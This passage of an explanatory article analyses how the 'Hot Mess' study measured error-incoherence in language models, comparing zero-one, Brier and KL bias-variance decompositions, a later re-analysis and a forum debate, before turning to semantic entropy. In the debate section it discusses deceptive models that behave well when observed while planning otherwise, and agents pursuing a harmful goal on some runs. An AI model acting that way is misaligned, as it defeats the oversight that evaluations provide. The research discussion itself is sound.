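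Domingos complains that the corrected bias can be negative, which obscures its meaning. When each question has one correct option, the corrected squared bias is half the share of pairs in which both answers are wrong, plus half the share in which both give the *same* wrong answer, so it can't be negative. With B correct, these shares are 21/45 and 11/45, which again gives 0.356.

The correction assumes independent answers, but the 30 answers to each GPQA question share ten prompts. In the extreme case where the prompt fully determines the answer, the 30 answers amount to ten independent ones, and the right factor is 10/9 rather than 30/29.

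A simple multiplication can't correct estimates based on the mode. Suppose a model chooses the correct one of two options with probability 0.55, so its true zero-one bias is 0. In a batch of ten answers, the wrong option leads outright 26% of the time and ties another 23% of the time. With 30 answers, it still leads 23% of the time. Whenever the wrong option leads, the estimated bias is 1. When the true bias is 0, the estimate can only be too high, so averaging over many such questions doesn't remove the error. James had the same problem with nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a point using the training examples closest to it. Bias estimates from 100 training sets were inaccurate, so James used 1,000, and even then the estimates were probably too high.

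### Zero-one bias and variance without a ratio

Hägele and colleagues analyzed multiple-choice questions using zero-one loss, the Brier score and the Kullback-Leibler divergence. They did not compute error-incoherence from the zero-one terms because the factor multiplying the variance changes from question to question, so the average bias and the average variance don't add up to the average error.

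Two questions are enough to demonstrate this. Suppose a model gives the answers in the table to both, and the correct answer is A on one and B on the other. Domingos's bias is 0 and 1, for an average of 0.5. The variance averages 0.5 and the error 0.6. Dividing the variance by the error gives 0.83, but dividing the bias by the error also gives 0.83, so neither is a share of the total. On the single question with A correct, the variance divided by the error is 1, and with B correct it is 0.71. (The Kullback-Leibler decomposition gives almost the same two values for these answers.)

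One could divide James's variance effect by the error instead. The effects of +0.5 and −0.3 average 0.1, which is 17% of the average error of 0.60 and leaves 83% for bias. These proportions add up to 100%, but on a set containing only questions like the one with B correct, the proportion due to variance would be −0.3/0.7, or −43%. Kohavi and Wolpert's terms, or equivalently those of the Brier score, add up to the error and are never negative. For the two questions together, they give a proportion due to variance of 0.31/0.60, or 52%.

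Hägele and colleagues report the bias and the variance separately for zero-one loss, on GPQA questions sorted by how long the models reasoned. Both rose with reasoning length and the variance rose faster, as it did with the other two measures. For zero-one loss, the rise in variance means that models gave their most common answer less often when they reasoned for longer. It doesn't show how much of the extra error came from this variation, because on questions where the most common answer was wrong, some of the other answers will have been correct.

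## GPQA and MMLU: decomposing error with the Kullback-Leibler divergence

Zero-one bias and variance do not add up to the error over a set of questions, so Hägele and colleagues used cross-entropy for their main results on GPQA and MMLU. Cross-entropy is a logarithmic loss for models that give each option a probability. Its bias and variance add up to the error on every question, and therefore over a whole benchmark.

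### From cross-entropy to bias and variance

Suppose that on each run a model gives every option *c* a probability $f_c$, and that option *g* is correct. The cross-entropy loss is −log $f_g$. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 at $f_g = 1$, 0.22 at $f_g = 0.8$, 1.61 at $f_g = 0.2$, 4.61 at $f_g = 0.01$ and infinite at $f_g = 0$.

The matching loss between two lists of probabilities, *z* and *f*, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

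$$D(z\|f) = \sum_c z_c \log\frac{z_c}{f_c}.$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is zero if the two lists of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. If *z* is the one-hot encoding of the correct answer, only the term for that option, *g*, remains, and the divergence equals −log $f_g$.

The central prediction is the list *z* with the smallest average divergence from the model's own reports. To find it, take the geometric mean of each option's probability over the runs, $G_c = \exp(E[\log f_c])$. A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary mean, and the ordinary means add up to 1, so the geometric means add up to some number *Z* that is at most 1. Dividing by *Z* gives a proper list of probabilities, the normalised geometric mean $\bar f_c = G_c/Z$. For any list *z*,

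$$E[D(z\|f)] = \sum_c z_c(\log z_c - \log G_c) = D(z\|\bar f) - \log Z,$$

because log $G_c$ = log $\bar f_c$ + log *Z* and the entries of *z* add up to 1. The right side is smallest when *z* equals $\bar f$, so $\bar f$ is the central prediction. Its average divergence from the reports, which is the variance, is −log *Z*.

Putting the one-hot correct answer in place of *z* gives the full decomposition:

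$$\underbrace{-E[\log f_g]}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{-\log \bar f_g}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{(-\log Z)}_{\text{variance}}.$$

The bias is the negative logarithm of the probability that the central prediction assigns to the correct option. The variance does not depend on which option is correct, and it is zero only if every run produces the same probabilities for the options.

Hägele and colleagues give correct bias and variance terms but omit the minus sign from the cross-entropy in both the main text and the appendix. As printed, the left side of their equation can't be positive and the right side can't be negative.

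Suppose a question has two options, the first is correct, and a model reports (0.8, 0.2) on one run and (0.2, 0.8) on another. The geometric mean for each option is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.4, so *Z* is 0.8 and the central prediction is (0.5, 0.5). The bias is −log 0.5 = 0.693 and the variance is −log 0.8 = 0.223. They add up to 0.916, the average of the two losses, so variance makes up 24% of the error. Under the Brier score, the squared bias is 0.5 and the variance is 0.18, so variance makes up 26% of the error.

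The two losses can differ much more. If the reports are (0.99, 0.01) and (0.5, 0.5), the ordinary mean for the first option is 0.745 but the normalised geometric mean is 0.909, because 0.01 is much further from 0.5 on a logarithmic scale than 0.99 is. The KL variance is 0.256 whichever option is correct. If the first option is correct, variance makes up 73% of the error under the KL divergence and 48% under the Brier score. If the second is correct, it makes up about 10% under both.

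### Which losses have a clean decomposition

Squared error and the KL divergence both belong to a family called Bregman divergences. Each member comes from a smooth function *F* whose graph curves upwards everywhere. The divergence of a prediction *x* from a target *y* is the height of *F* at *y* above the tangent drawn at *x*:

$$D_F(y\|x) = F(y) - F(x) - \nabla F(x)\cdot(y-x).$$

With *F*(*x*) = *x*², a target of 3 and a prediction of 1, this is 9 − 1 − 2 × 2 = 4, the squared difference. For the KL divergence, *F* is the sum of $x_c \log x_c$ over the options.

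*A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (Pfau, 2025) gives a short proof that every Bregman divergence has an exact decomposition. The central prediction is the point where the slope of *F* equals the average of its slopes at the model's predictions. This is the ordinary mean for squared error, where the slope is 2*x*, and the geometric mean for the KL divergence, where the slope is log *x* + 1. Pfau first posted the proof on a personal website in 2013, and the new version credits earlier derivations. Tom Heskes published the KL case in 1998.

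Pfau's rule needs an adjustment for probabilities, because the geometric means generally don't add up to 1. In the first example they are (0.4, 0.4). If we use that list as the central prediction and extend the KL formula to lists that don't add up to 1, the error of 0.916 splits into a bias of 0.716 and a variance of 0.200, instead of 0.693 and 0.223. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, proves that the decomposition remains exact when the central prediction has to add up to 1.

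In the same work, Heskes answers the question of which losses allow such a decomposition, which Wood and colleagues still listed as open in 2023. Heskes calls a decomposition "clean" if the expected loss is always the sum of three terms. The noise term depends only on the correct answers, the variance depends only on the predictions, and the bias is the loss between the central answer and the central prediction. The theorem covers losses that are continuous, never negative, and zero only when the answer and the prediction are identical. If such a loss has a clean decomposition, it must be a Bregman divergence, possibly after an invertible change of variables applied to both answers and predictions.

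The proof starts with two predictions and shifts both slightly so that the central prediction stays the same. The bias then also stays the same for every possible correct answer, so the expected loss and the variance must change by equal amounts. This requirement forces the part of the loss that depends on both the answer and the prediction into a product form, which leads to the Bregman formula.

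The converse needs further conditions, and it can fail when probabilities must add up to 1. For example, a loss equal to twice the sum of squared differences between the *square roots* of the probabilities is squared error after a change of variables. If the first option is correct, the reports (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) have an average loss of 1.317. The central prediction is (0.45, 0.45), and the bias of 1.117 and variance of 0.200 add up to the average loss. If the central prediction must add up to 1, it becomes (0.5, 0.5), and the bias and variance add up to 1.377, which is more than the average loss.

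Heskes uses symmetry to rule out a clean decomposition for zero-one loss. The only symmetric losses with a clean decomposition are squared distances, again up to a change of variables. Squared distances violate the triangle inequality, which requires that a detour never be shorter than the direct route. For example, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. Zero-one loss and absolute error both satisfy the inequality, so neither can have a clean decomposition.

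Zero-one loss is discontinuous, so a theorem about continuous losses may not apply to it, but the ten answers in the previous section (5 A, 3 B, 2 C) show directly that it has no clean decomposition. The error rate is 0.5 if A is correct, 0.7 for B, 0.8 for C and 1 for D. In a clean decomposition, the variance would be the same number *V* in all four cases and the bias could only be 0 or 1. The error could then take only two values, *V* and 1 + *V*, but here it takes four. Kohavi and Wolpert's terms avoid this problem because their central prediction is a list of each option's share of the answers, not a single option.

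### Probabilities or letters

The one-hot vector for a wrong letter gives the correct option a probability of 0, so its cross-entropy is infinite. Hägele and colleagues therefore add 10⁻¹² to every probability and rescale them to sum to 1, which reduces the cross-entropy of a wrong letter to 27.6.

Suppose the model in the first example reports only its preferred letter, so its answers are (1, 0) and (0, 1). After smoothing, the geometric mean for each option is about 10⁻⁶, so *Z* is about 2 × 10⁻⁶ and the variance, −log *Z*, is 13.1.

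| Response | Loss | Bias | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | KL | 0.693 | 0.223 | 0.24 |
| Probabilities | Brier | 0.500 | 0.180 | 0.26 |
| Letters | KL | 0.693 | 13.1 | 0.95 |
| Letters | Brier | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.50 |

The central prediction is (0.5, 0.5) in every row, so the response format doesn't affect the bias. Switching to letters multiplies the Brier variance by 2.8 and the KL variance by 59. A letter omits the 20% chance the model still gave the other option, and the logarithm heavily penalizes the apparent certainty.

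The figure of 0.95 also depends on the smoothing constant. It would be 0.80 with a constant of 10⁻³ and 0.97 with 10⁻²⁴. This dependence arises when letters tie; the constant has almost no effect on the ratio when one letter clearly leads, as Graham and colleagues' approximate formula for letter answers implies.

Stated probabilities cause a similar difficulty if any of them is exactly zero. The model from the previous section gave A a probability of 0.6 on two runs and 0 on a third. The zero lowers the geometric mean for A to about 0.00007, so the central prediction gives B a probability of almost 1. If A is correct, the bias is 8.94 and the variance is 0.61. Variance is then only 6% of the error, although the model favoured A on two of its three runs. Under the Brier score, variance is 18% of the error. Heskes notes that Bregman divergences are inherently sensitive to outliers, and a stated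 probability of zero is an extreme outlier under the KL divergence.

Zeros also have a large effect on the sum over questions. One report that gives the correct option a probability of 0 adds as much to the total error as 30 reports that give it 0.4. If a few questions have many zeros, they can largely determine the error-incoherence of the whole benchmark.

### How the models answered

The variance on GPQA and MMLU includes the effects of both random sampling and switching between ten sets of worked examples in the prompt (few-shot contexts). To save computation, Hägele and colleagues used only 100 questions from each MMLU subject, or 5,700 in total.

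Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini answered in both formats. In the probability version, the models were prompted to reason step by step and then, instead of choosing an option, to estimate the probability that each one was correct, with the four probabilities adding up to 1. The team wanted to let the models express uncertainty and so reduce their error-incoherence. Sonnet 4 got the format wrong on fewer than 0.1% of responses and o4-mini on 0.9% to 1.8%, depending on how much reasoning the settings allowed, while o3-mini never did.

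The main results for these three models use the probability version. Results from letters show the same trends, so the response format does not explain them. The open-weight families (Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3) answered only with letters, so a value for Qwen3 is not comparable with the main value for o3-mini. In the two-run example, changing only the response format moved the share from 0.24 to 0.95.

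Gemma 3 and Llama 3 are not reasoning models, so the team prompted them to write out their reasoning. On GPQA they tended to imitate the worked examples, which contained no reasoning, so the team removed the examples for these two families. Their GPQA variance therefore comes only from random sampling. When a response contained no readable answer, which happened only with these two families, the team recorded equal probabilities for all options. With four options, such a response has an error of 1.39 under the KL divergence, about 5% of the error for a wrong letter, and 0.75 under the Brier score, or 38% of the error for a wrong letter. Hägele and colleagues attribute slight differences between the two measures partly to this substitution.

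The estimates also have a small systematic error. Hägele and colleagues write that they know of no unbiased estimators for the KL or Brier terms. For the Brier score, the correction in the previous section also works for stated probabilities. For the KL divergence, a result in *Understanding the bias-variance tradeoff of Bregman divergences* (Adlam, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) at least gives the direction of the error. It implies that computing the central prediction from a limited batch of answers overestimates the bias on average and underestimates the variance by the same amount. Measured error-incoherence therefore tends to be too low.

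### Longer reasoning, larger models

Hägele and colleagues grouped the questions by the average length of a model's reasoning. On GPQA, error-incoherence rose with reasoning length for every model, with slopes that differed between model families. Within the Qwen3 family, the levels and slopes were nearly the same at every size, although the larger models were more accurate.

Accuracy fell as reasoning got longer, so this comparison mixes reasoning length with how difficult the questions are for models. GPQA's human difficulty ratings barely predicted reasoning length, but different models' reasoning lengths correlated with each other. When the team split the answers to each question at the median length, as it did with the SWE-bench runs, the longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence and similar accuracy. Even so, uncertainty on a particular run could cause both longer reasoning and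 a less predictable answer.

Larger reasoning budgets, by contrast, raised accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence, except for Sonnet 4. Longer reasoning than usual on a question is therefore a sign of variable errors, but the budget results do not suggest that more reasoning causes them. Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger budgets help models backtrack and correct mistakes, but the companies have not published how the budgets work. As a partial check, the team measured how often the word "Wait" appeared in Qwen3's reasoning, relative to its length. A higher rate was associated with higher error-incoherence on MMLU but had no clear relation to it on GPQA.

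To study the effect of model size, the team grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Both bias and variance fell as models got larger. On the easy questions, variance fell faster than bias, so error-incoherence dropped. On the hardest group, variance fell more slowly than bias, so error-incoherence rose or stayed level. As in the earlier comparison of a weak and a strong coding model, error-incoherence can rise even when bias and variance both fall.

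The evidence on model size is weaker than the evidence on reasoning length. Hägele and colleagues call the size trend on the hardest Qwen3 questions noisy. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence also rose with size for Gemma 3, but not for Llama 3. Across the Qwen3 results, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence much better than model size did. The size results also come entirely from letter answers, and Graham and colleagues found that four other measures of the same answers fell with size in all three model families.

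### Averaging several answers

If variance comes from independent random draws, averaging several answers should reduce it. Hägele and colleagues tested this by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question. For group sizes up to 32, they averaged the stated probabilities within each of ten non-overlapping groups and compared the averages. Under the Brier score, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size and the bias stayed constant. In the two-run example, averaging ten answers would cut the Brier variance from 0.18 to 0.018 and its share of the error from 26% to 3%.

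Under the KL divergence, the variance also fell sharply, but the bias drifted slightly downwards as the groups grew. Hägele and colleagues attribute this drift to smoothing, and zeros could plausibly cause it. If a group contains one report of 0 and one of 0.6, the average is 0.3, which doesn't have the extreme logarithm that 0 does.

Smoothing can't be the whole explanation, though, because averaging probabilities can change the KL bias even when none of them are zero. Adlam and colleagues prove this with a model that outputs (0.8, 0.2) half the time and (0.6, 0.4) the other half. Its central prediction gives the first option a probability of 0.710. The average of two independent outputs is (0.8, 0.2) a quarter of the time, (0.6, 0.4) a quarter of the time and (0.7, 0.3) otherwise, which lowers the central prediction for the first option to 0.705. The bias therefore rises from 0.342 to 0.349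 if the first option is correct, and falls from 1.238 to 1.221 if the second is correct. The variance halves in both cases, from 0.025 to 0.012.

The small number of groups may add to the drift. With ten groups, the estimated Brier bias is on average too high by a tenth of the variance, and this excess shrinks as averaging reduces the variance. The estimated KL bias has a similar excess.

Adlam and colleagues also prove that averaging the *logarithms* of the probabilities, and then normalising, leaves the true KL bias unchanged. In experiments with image classifiers in *Ensembling over Classifiers* (2022), averaging probabilities reduced the KL bias, while averaging logarithms kept it constant. The same comparison on o4-mini's 320 answers, with smoothing applied before the averaging, would show how much of its drift comes from averaging probabilities and how much from the small number of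 groups.

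## The same answers measured in five ways: the October 2026 re-analysis

In a re-analysis published in October 2026, Graham and colleagues used the raw multiple-choice answers from the Hot Mess study to compute the four measures that fell as model size increased. They attribute the rise in error-incoherence to how the Kullback-Leibler (KL) decomposition handles letter answers.

### Short formulas for letter answers

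After smoothing, the log-probability in a letter answer is almost 0 for the chosen option and −27.6 for each of the others. Write *L* for 27.6. An option that receives a share $p_c$ of the answers then has an average log-probability of about −(1 − $p_c$)*L*, so its geometric mean over the runs is

$$G_c \approx e^{-(1-p_c)L}.$$

The error is minus the average log-probability of the correct option, or (1 − p_g)*L*. The variance is −log *Z*, where *Z* is the sum of the geometric means. Because *L* is so large, the modal option normally supplies almost all of that sum. If it leads the runner-up by 20 percentage points, its geometric mean is about 250 times as large. The variance is then close to (1 − p_m)*L*, and the bias is the rest of the error:

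$$\text{error} \approx (1-p_g)L, \qquad \text{bias} \approx (p_m-p_g)L, \qquad \text{variance} \approx (1-p_m)L.$$

Graham and colleagues found that these approximations closely track what the study's own code computes. *L* cancels when one divides variance by error, so over a set of questions

$$\text{error-incoherence} \approx \frac{\sum_i (1-p_{m,i})}{\sum_i (1-p_{g,i})}.$$

This ratio is the number of answers that differ from the model's modal answer divided by the number of wrong answers, which is equivalent to Domingos's variance divided by the error rate. Hägele and colleagues avoided this ratio for zero-one loss, but their KL measure is almost identical to it for letter answers.

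### When the modal answer is correct

If the modal answer is correct, p_m equals p_g, so the bias is zero and the ratio is 1, however rarely the model gives a different answer. To illustrate this, Graham and colleagues made up four sets of nine answers to a three-option question and scored them with the study's released code. The table gives their results, along with the Brier version and the share of answers that differ from the mode, both calculated from the same counts.

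| Correct answer A | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Error-incoherence (KL) | Error-incoherence (Brier) | Share differing from the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.889 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.111 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 0.578 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 0.500 | 0.67 |

The models in the first two rows depart from their usual answer equally often, but one scores eight times as high as the other. The model in the last row answers at random and still scores slightly lower than the first. Its score is below 1 only because three geometric means tie, which makes *Z* three times as large as the approximation assumes and moves log 3, or 1.10, from the variance to the bias. The error is 18.42, so the ratio of variance to error is 17.32/18.42, or 0.940.

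A value of 1 for the first row is defensible as a description of the model's errors, because the model makes all of them by departing from its usual answer, and a majority vote over many runs would almost always remove them. But it is wrong to call the model's behaviour "maximally incoherent", since the model gives the same answer eight times out of nine.

Error-incoherence also ignores whether the wrong answers agree with each other, because it compares each answer only with the modal answer. Suppose the first model answered 90 times, choosing A on 80 runs and B on 10. All 10 wrong answers would be the same, yet its error-incoherence would still be 1. An agent that behaved well on eight runs out of nine and pursued the same harmful goal on every ninth run would therefore count as a hot mess.

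### Five, three and two

The table shows every decomposition so far applied to the ten answers from the zero-one section (5 A, 3 B, 2 C, no D). Each cell gives the bias plus the amount that variance adds to the error.

| Decomposition | A correct | Variance share | B correct | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, letter answers | 0.00 + 13.81 | 1.00 | 5.53 + 13.81 | 0.71 |
| Brier score | 0.38 + 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.78 + 0.62 | 0.44 |
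| Kohavi and Wolpert | 0.19 + 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.39 + 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Domingos | 0 + 0.5 | 1.00 | 1 − 0.3 | none |

In the last row, variance lowers the error when B is correct, so it has no meaningful share.

The KL and Brier rows use the same answers and the same correct option, and they differ by a factor of 1.6 in both columns. The Brier variance is $1-\sum_k p_k^2$ and the Brier error of a letter answer is twice its zero-one loss, so the Brier share is

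$$\frac{1-\sum_k p_k^2}{2(1-p_g)}.$$

The numerator is between 1 − p_m and 2(1 − p_m). Apart from the small correction for ties, the Brier share for letter answers is therefore between half the KL share and the full KL share. It is close to the full KL share for a model that nearly always gives the same answer, as in the first row of the previous table, and half the KL share for a model that spreads its answers evenly.

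None of these shares shows whether the wrong answers agree. If A is correct, the wrong answers are three Bs and two Cs, and 4 of the 10 possible pairs match. If B is correct, they are five As and two Cs, and 11 of 21 pairs match. Agreement among wrong answers is arguably closer to the Hot Mess study's original question, and it would be easy to compute from the same data.

### Entropy, self-disagreement, flips and lapses

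Graham and colleagues compared error-incoherence with four common measures of consistency:

- Answer entropy is $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$. It is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and grows as the answers spread out.
- Self-disagreement is how often two answers to the same question differ.
- The flip rate is how often an answer differs from the model's most common one, 1 − p_m.
- The lapse rate is how often the model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right.

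For the ten answers above, the entropy is 1.03, the self-disagreement is 0.69 (31 of 45 pairs), and the flip rate is 0.5. Unlike the lapse rate, these measures don't use the answer key, so their values are the same whichever option is correct.

The comparison covers Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 on the hardest fifth of MMLU, meaning the questions on which the largest model in each family reasoned longest. Error-incoherence was higher for the largest model than for the smallest in Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The other four measures were lower for the largest model in all three families. The same four fell on GPQA too, both on the full set and on its hardest fifth. (These are comparisons between the two ends of each family, and a measure can go up and down in between.)

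The choice of questions probably makes the falls in the four measures more convincing. Longer reasoning goes with more variable answers, so picking questions by the largest model's reasoning length may favour those on which that model's answers are especially variable. That would raise its variability relative to the smaller models, yet the four measures still fell. However, the selection could partly explain the rise in error-incoherence.

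A made-up test of ten questions shows how one set of answers can produce both trends. The small model gives its modal answer 80% of the time, and that answer is correct on four questions. The large model gives its modal answer 90% of the time, and that answer is correct on nine. On each question, a model's remaining answers are all the same, and they are correct whenever the modal answer is wrong.

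| Measure | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Answer entropy | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Self-disagreement | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Flip rate | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lapse rate | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Error-incoherence (KL) | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Error-incoherence (Brier) | 0.29 | 0.50 |

The large model is steadier than the small one on every direct measure. Its error-incoherence is higher because its flip rate is half the small model's, while its error rate is less than a third of the small model's.

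Two of the four alternatives measure the variance that error-incoherence divides by the error. The flip rate is the KL variance divided by *L*, and self-disagreement is the Brier variance, apart from the correction for pairing an answer with itself. Finding that flip rates fall with model size therefore means finding that variance falls with size, which Hägele and colleagues had reported for MMLU. The two teams agree on the data but disagree about whether to divide the variance by the error.

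Dividing by the error makes sense for asking what failures look like when they happen, as Hägele and colleagues did. A flip rate can't be used for this because it includes changes from a wrong answer to the right one. But the ratio is a poor guide to whether larger models behave less consistently, though many readers took the result that way.

### Does higher accuracy explain the size trend?

Graham and colleagues argue that the ratio climbs towards 1 as accuracy improves, and that this alone can produce the trend with model size. The ten-question test shows that this can happen, but it doesn't always. On the easy MMLU questions, larger models were more accurate and their error-incoherence was lower.

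Suppose a small model is tested repeatedly on 100 easy questions. It answers each of 95 correctly on 90% of runs and gives the same wrong answer to the other five every time. Its error-incoherence is 9.5/14.5, or 0.66. If a larger model misses each of the 95 on only 2% of runs but still always misses the other five, its error-incoherence is 1.9/6.9, or 0.28. Mistakes in the answer key would create questions like these five.

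The ratio therefore rises if a larger model mainly stops repeating wrong answers, and falls if it mainly stops lapsing. The result on hard questions suggests that extra size removes repeated wrong answers faster than it removes variation, at least in Qwen3 and Gemma 3, although the Qwen3 trend is noisy.

The criticism also applies to the Brier score. For letter answers, the Brier share moves closer to the KL share as a model becomes steadier, so the Brier share can rise even more steeply with size. In the ten-question test, the KL share rises by a factor of 1.6 and the Brier share by a factor of 1.75. Hägele and colleagues report that error-incoherence tends to increase with size on the hardest GPQA questions, and that the KL and Brier results differ only slightly.

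The re-analysis doesn't cover two other results on size or intelligence because neither involves letter answers. In the synthetic task, larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance. The smaller networks stalled when they could no longer follow the path to the minimum, and stalling also reduced their variance. The formulas with *L* don't apply to distances from a minimum, but the general caution still applies because the larger networks' ratio rose while their total error fell.

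The other result is a survey from Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 blog post. Four people listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations. Five others ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six more ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower on coherence. The survey had only eleven raters, and those who ranked coherence judged how well an entity's behaviour fits a single, self-consistent set of goals, which is different from the share of variance in its errors.

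### The reasoning-length result

The criticism is much weaker against the finding that error-incoherence rises with reasoning length. On GPQA, accuracy fell as reasoning got longer. If error-incoherence merely followed accuracy, it would have fallen too. For letter answers, error-incoherence and the error rate can both rise only if the flip rate rises by a larger factor than the error rate. Hägele and colleagues plotted zero-one variance, which is the flip rate for letter answers, against reasoning length, and it did rise.

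The comparison of shorter and longer answers to the same questions is even safer. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, so for letter answers the ratios also had similar denominators, and a higher ratio means a higher flip rate. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* objects that long reasoning can justify more of the options. That objection still stands, but it concerns the cause of the variation, and the critique accepts the correlation.

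The main GPQA results for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini also used stated probabilities, to which the short formulas don't apply. Suppose the first of two options is correct, and a model states probabilities of (0.8, 0.2) on nine runs and (0.2, 0.8) on the tenth. The bias is 0.285 and the variance is 0.077, so error-incoherence is 0.21. If the model gave only its preferred letter on the same ten runs, error-incoherence would be 1.00. With stated probabilities, a correct modal answer doesn't force error-incoherence to 1, because the central prediction keeps some of the uncertainty in the model's answers. The short formulas become relevant again if the stated probabilities are very close to 0 and 1.

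The safety questions from Model-Written Evals are an exception, because the frontier models did choose an option and the target was the answer that the dataset labels as aligned with safety. A model that picked the aligned option on 29 of 30 runs would have an error-incoherence of about 1 on that question. Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence also grew with reasoning length on these sets, but they describe some of the results as noisy and left out sets without noticeable trends. Ruling out the effect that Graham and colleagues describe would require checking whether the models chose the aligned answer more often on the questions they reasoned about for longer.

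### The argument over the word "incoherence"

Critics had objected to the measure before the re-analysis. On 4 February 2026, the user RobertM posted *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* on LessWrong, a forum where many readers work on AI risk. RobertM's main complaint was that the study defined "incoherence" as a share of error and then drew conclusions that depend on the word's everyday meaning.

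RobertM's example was a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Variance makes up 99.9% of its error, so it is extremely "incoherent", although it rarely errs. Conversely, a broken model that gives the same output to every input is perfectly "coherent".

Sohl-Dickstein answered for the team. He accepted the point about the broken model, but said the measure is undefined for a rock until someone specifies what the rock is supposed to do. He thought the model in the first example would be much better to have, because any goal it pursued against its training would change between runs and over time. That last step is doubtful, because a model's errors can all be identical and still count entirely as variance, as in the case of 80 As and 10 Bs.

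The same difficulty affects their exchange about deceptive models, which behave well under observation while planning to do something else later. RobertM objected that the study more or less assumes there are no such models. Sohl-Dickstein replied that they would consistently cause an outcome nobody wanted, and that this is bias. He is right about a model that misbehaves on most runs. But a model that rarely misbehaves would have a correct modal answer, and one that behaves well throughout a test would make no errors to decompose.

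They also disagreed about model size. RobertM called the evidence mixed at best, pointing out that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of MMLU questions and rose only slightly on the hardest. He thought the rises in Qwen3 looked like noise. Sohl-Dickstein instead counted by type of experiment, and said that the survey and the synthetic task both showed a clear increase, while only the benchmark results were mixed. Because the survey was small and the synthetic task is simple, RobertM's reading of the evidence on actual language models seems more accurate.

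RobertM also objected that the small networks in the synthetic task miss the minimum because they lack the ability to reach it, so their bias is not evidence of a tendency to pursue the wrong goal. But David Johnston, a commenter who defended parts of the study, argued that if bias falls faster than variance as networks get larger, that is some evidence that models learn the right target before they can reach it reliably.

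Johnston also gave the best argument for caring about the ratio. Many people who worry about AI expect highly capable systems to be good at achieving goals in general, but expect training to control only loosely which goals they have. A system with the wrong goal could identify the best action for that goal and would have little reason to choose at random, so it should fail in the same way each time. Errors with high variance and low bias would therefore be evidence against this view. Johnston still called the study's evidence about more capable AI extremely weak.

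Another commenter noted that choosing at random is sometimes the best policy. In rock-paper-scissors, the safest strategy is to play each move a third of the time, so an excellent player would look inconsistent across runs. This doesn't affect GPQA or MMLU, where each question has one correct option, but extending the measure to negotiation or other strategic tasks would require the target to be a good result rather than a particular move.

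Commenting on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a member of the team conceded that the term "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The comment listed two other kinds of coherence that the study had not measured: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors *within* one transcript resemble each other. The team settled on "error-incoherence", and the abstract of the conference paper by Hägele and colleagues also uses that term.

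In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between model intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent", and the result on longer tasks the most robust finding. They changed the heading "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" to "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent", and added a paragraph on the limits of a method that needs well-defined targets. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the original post, which the team had put together much more hastily than the paper.

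The replies date from February, so they don't address the October formulas directly, but they include a relevant clarification that error-incoherence is separate from how consistent a model's successful runs are. Under that reading, a model that is right eight times out of nine can score 1 without contradiction. Graham and colleagues nevertheless describe the study as claiming that coherence degrades with model size. That is a stronger claim than the revised post makes, and stronger than the original abstract, which says the effect of size depends on the experiment.

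Graham and colleagues use "incoherent" in yet another sense, for a model whose repeated answers to one question are such that no single agent could sincerely endorse them all. In their own 175-question study, they test for this without an answer key, so the score does not depend on accuracy.

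## Factual questions answered in free text: grouping answers by meaning

Two answers to a multiple-choice question are the same if they have the same letter. Free-text answers are harder to compare because a model can state the same fact in many ways. If every distinct wording counts as a separate answer, the answer distribution mostly reflects differences in phrasing.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, asked Meta's LLaMA 2 Chat 70B which sector of construction refineries and power plants belong to. Three sampled answers were worded differently, but all named the industrial sector (one called it "heavy industrial"). When asked what the protein STARD10 does, the model gave three answers that described unrelated functions, in cell movement, genetic recombination and fat metabolism. Grouping answers by wording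 gives each answer a one-third share, so the Brier variance is 0.67 for both questions. Grouping them by meaning lowers the variance to 0 for the refinery question but leaves it at 0.67 for the protein question.

Requiring exact wording also inflates the error rate. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) scored a model's answers to CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. Its accuracy was 82% when an answer only had to overlap sufficiently with the reference answer, and 65% when the two had to match exactly.

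### The semantic entropy procedure

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy, the entropy of the answer distribution over answer classes (groups of answers with the same meaning). The procedure has five steps:

1. **Sampling.** Ask one model the same question several times, usually ten.
2. **Entailment.** Use a second model, the judge, to decide whether one answer implies another and vice versa. Two answers have the same meaning only if the implication holds in both directions. The judge sees the question too, because "Paris" alone is not a statement and implies nothing. As an answer to "What is the capital of France?", it implies the full sentence.
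3. **Greedy clustering.** Let the first answer start a class. Compare each later answer with the first member of every existing class, and start a new class if none matches.
4. **Class shares.** Add up the probabilities that the model gave to the wordings in each class. If these are not available, count the answers in the class instead.
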